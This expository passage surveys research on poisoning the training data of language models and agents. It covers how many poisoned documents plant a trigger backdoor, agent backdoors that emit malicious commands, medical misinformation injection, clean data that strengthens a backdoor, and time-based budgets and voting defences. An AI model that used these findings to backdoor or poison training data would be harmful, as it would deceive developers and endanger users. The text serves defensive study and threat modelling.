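Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. Each model got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the usual recommendation, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035%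 of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest one's.

Whether an attacker who controls 0.001% of the training tokens can succeed depends on the size of the model. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so this share allows about 70 of them for the smallest model, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest model it allows about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needs.

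Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further for a particular purpose. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026), a later study of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), reports similar results from 161 fine-tuning runs with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000.

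The number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent produce a malicious command whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then put them through several stages of clean training. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent.

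A rare trigger, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, had a much lower success rate, 10.5% for the larger agent. This fell to 1.4% in a single training run when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents. That was still ten times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed, although the total amount of text was similar because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. The experiment shows that 250 documents are not always enough, but it can't show whether the number needed would stay constant in a larger corpus, because all the models saw the same amount of text.

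Souly and colleagues also left open whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training. In their experiments, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

#### Where a share is the right unit

A trigger appears only in poisoned samples, so no clean sample pairs it with the correct output. That is probably why adding clean samples does so little to weaken the attack. An attacker who wants to lower a model's general quality, however, has to compete with all the clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that this kind of damage, measured by how much worse a model predicts clean text, follows an approximate power law in the poisoned share of the data.

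Medical misinformation lies between these cases. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical claims. This was one million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital group, attributes the weakness to the models' reliance on unverified web text.

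This attack has no secret trigger, and its false claims compete with accurate text about the same subject. Its success therefore probably depends on the false claims' share of the text on that subject, which can be thousands of times larger than their 0.001% share of the whole corpus. Nightshade exploited the same fact about picture captions. An attack budget stated as a share of the whole corpus doesn't show how exposed a rarely discussed disease might be.

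Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that makes no assumption about how many samples the attacker can corrupt. It compares a model's answers with a database of biomedical knowledge. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

#### When clean data strengthen the poison

In all these experiments, clean data either weakened an attack or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which an attack needs clean data to work. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy gave German answers to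 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training does not explain this. The same number of training steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it was zero when either none or all of them were.

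Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the learner can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly attributes German to the task. Clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. If n_p is the number of poisoned samples and n_c the number of clean ones, the backdoor's strength on a scale from 0 to 1 is

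L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the learner resists linking German with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned samples, L is then 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean samples. With 100 poisoned samples, L cannot exceed about 0.06, however many clean samples there are. The experiments also had a minimum of about 500 poisoned lists.

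The effect also occurred without number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch and the wrong label 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised the share of other patched digits it mistook for a 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another test, they fine-tuned a language model on examples of cheating at tasks, under an instruction asking for such behaviour. Diluting these examples with normal answers raised the rate of harmful replies under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

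These results are consistent with the definition of a budget, because a limit of 50% also allows the attacker to poison 30%, so the worst case never improves as the limit rises. But they undermine the common practice of testing a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone. Finding no problem that way is little evidence of what the batch will do in a mixture. An experiment at the highest permitted share may likewise miss the most harmful share.

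It is too early to say how common the effect is. Besides the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on data they constructed themselves. One learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. They also cite earlier work on number lists, in which the transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a clean model.

### Budgets measured in time

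A limit on the number of samples means little if an attacker can open another thousand accounts for almost nothing. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting the attack's timing instead. Every sample has a date on which it became available. If data collection ends at time T, and the earliest and latest samples that the attacker inserted or removed have dates t₁ and t₂, then

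earliness = T − t₁ + 1

duration = t₂ − t₁ + 1

Earliness measures how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration measures how long it lasted. During the attack, the attacker may insert or remove any number of samples.

Temporal aggregation is a defence that splits the training data by date. The developer trains one model per period on the data of the last n periods, and the latest k models vote. Suppose 25 monthly models classify a headline, with 20 voting "politics", including the ten newest, and five voting "travel". If the attack began at most seven months ago, it can affect only the seven newest models. Even if nearly every headline from those months is fake and all seven models switch to "travel", "politics" still wins by 13 votes to 12.

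The bound on duration also covers attacks that ended long ago. If each model trains on three months of data, poison from one month can affect up to three models, and an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + 2 models. The same vote therefore withstands any attack that lasted at most five months.

The guarantee requires that attackers can't backdate samples, so it suits uploads and edits to an encyclopedia with reliable records. An attacker who takes over an expired domain can change a picture years after it was listed, so the assumption fails if the developer dates each picture by its entry in the old list. Dating pictures by when the developer first downloads them would avoid this.

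Wang and Feizi's attack model doesn't fit deletion requests, because it requires every removed sample to date from the time of the attack, and a user can ask today for the deletion of a photograph from ten years ago. A time limit doesn't help against someone who has posted fakes steadily for years. The method also needs enough data in each period. The news archive that Wang and Feizi used as a benchmark has about 2,700 headlines a month.

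### The cost of a wrong choice

An attack model that is too weak gives false assurance. Suppose a developer downloads LAION-400M without checking hashes, splits it among 250 models and lets them vote. A unanimous vote is certified against at most 125 added samples. The proof is correct, but an attacker can insert about 41,000 samples for $60.

Misjudging which operation an attacker can perform can do as much harm as misjudging the attacker's budget. For example, a developer who assumes that deletion requests only remove samples, but accepts altered copies of pictures, is unprepared for the far more destructive attacks these copies allow.

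Assuming an attack model that is too strong wastes data and reduces accuracy. To certify a vote against 41,000 added fakes, the developer would need at least 82,000 models, each trained on about 5,000 pictures. If the developer treated the fakes as replacements, each could change two votes, so the number of models would double to 164,000, with 2,500 pictures each. Models trained on so little data would be poor at matching pictures with text.

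It is often easier to limit what attackers can reach. A hash check stops all 41,000 fakes without any voting. But it rejects every changed picture because any change may be an attack, and on CC-3M the developer would lose 62% of the pictures still online. The only drawback of holding back a Wikipedia snapshot for a day is the delay.

Many systems face several kinds of attacker at once. A photo-sharing site has strangers who upload pictures, owners who alter their own, users who delete them, and employees with access to everything. Treating all of these as one strong attacker is safe but overestimates the damage they can do. Suppose the site expects up to 1,000 fake uploads and ten replacements by an insider. With a separate budget for each, the attacks can change at most 1,020 votes. If the site counts all 1,010 changes as replacements, it has to allow for 2,020, which requires almost twice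 the lead.

| Who has access | Operation | Budget unit | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public uploaders | addition | accepted samples, or time | public tools, little of the data |
| Buyers of expired domains | replacement, or addition to what is still online; captions fixed | money, or share of data for sale | the full list of addresses and captions |
| Editors of a wiki | replacement or addition | time before the snapshot | the text and the schedule |
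| Insiders with database access | any | changes made before an audit | the data, often the training method |
| Owners of pictures | bounded change | distortion per picture and share of pictures controlled | their own pictures |
| Users with deletion rights, data strikers | removal | people | their own data |
| Censors | removal by a third party | topics | the source, perhaps not the learner |
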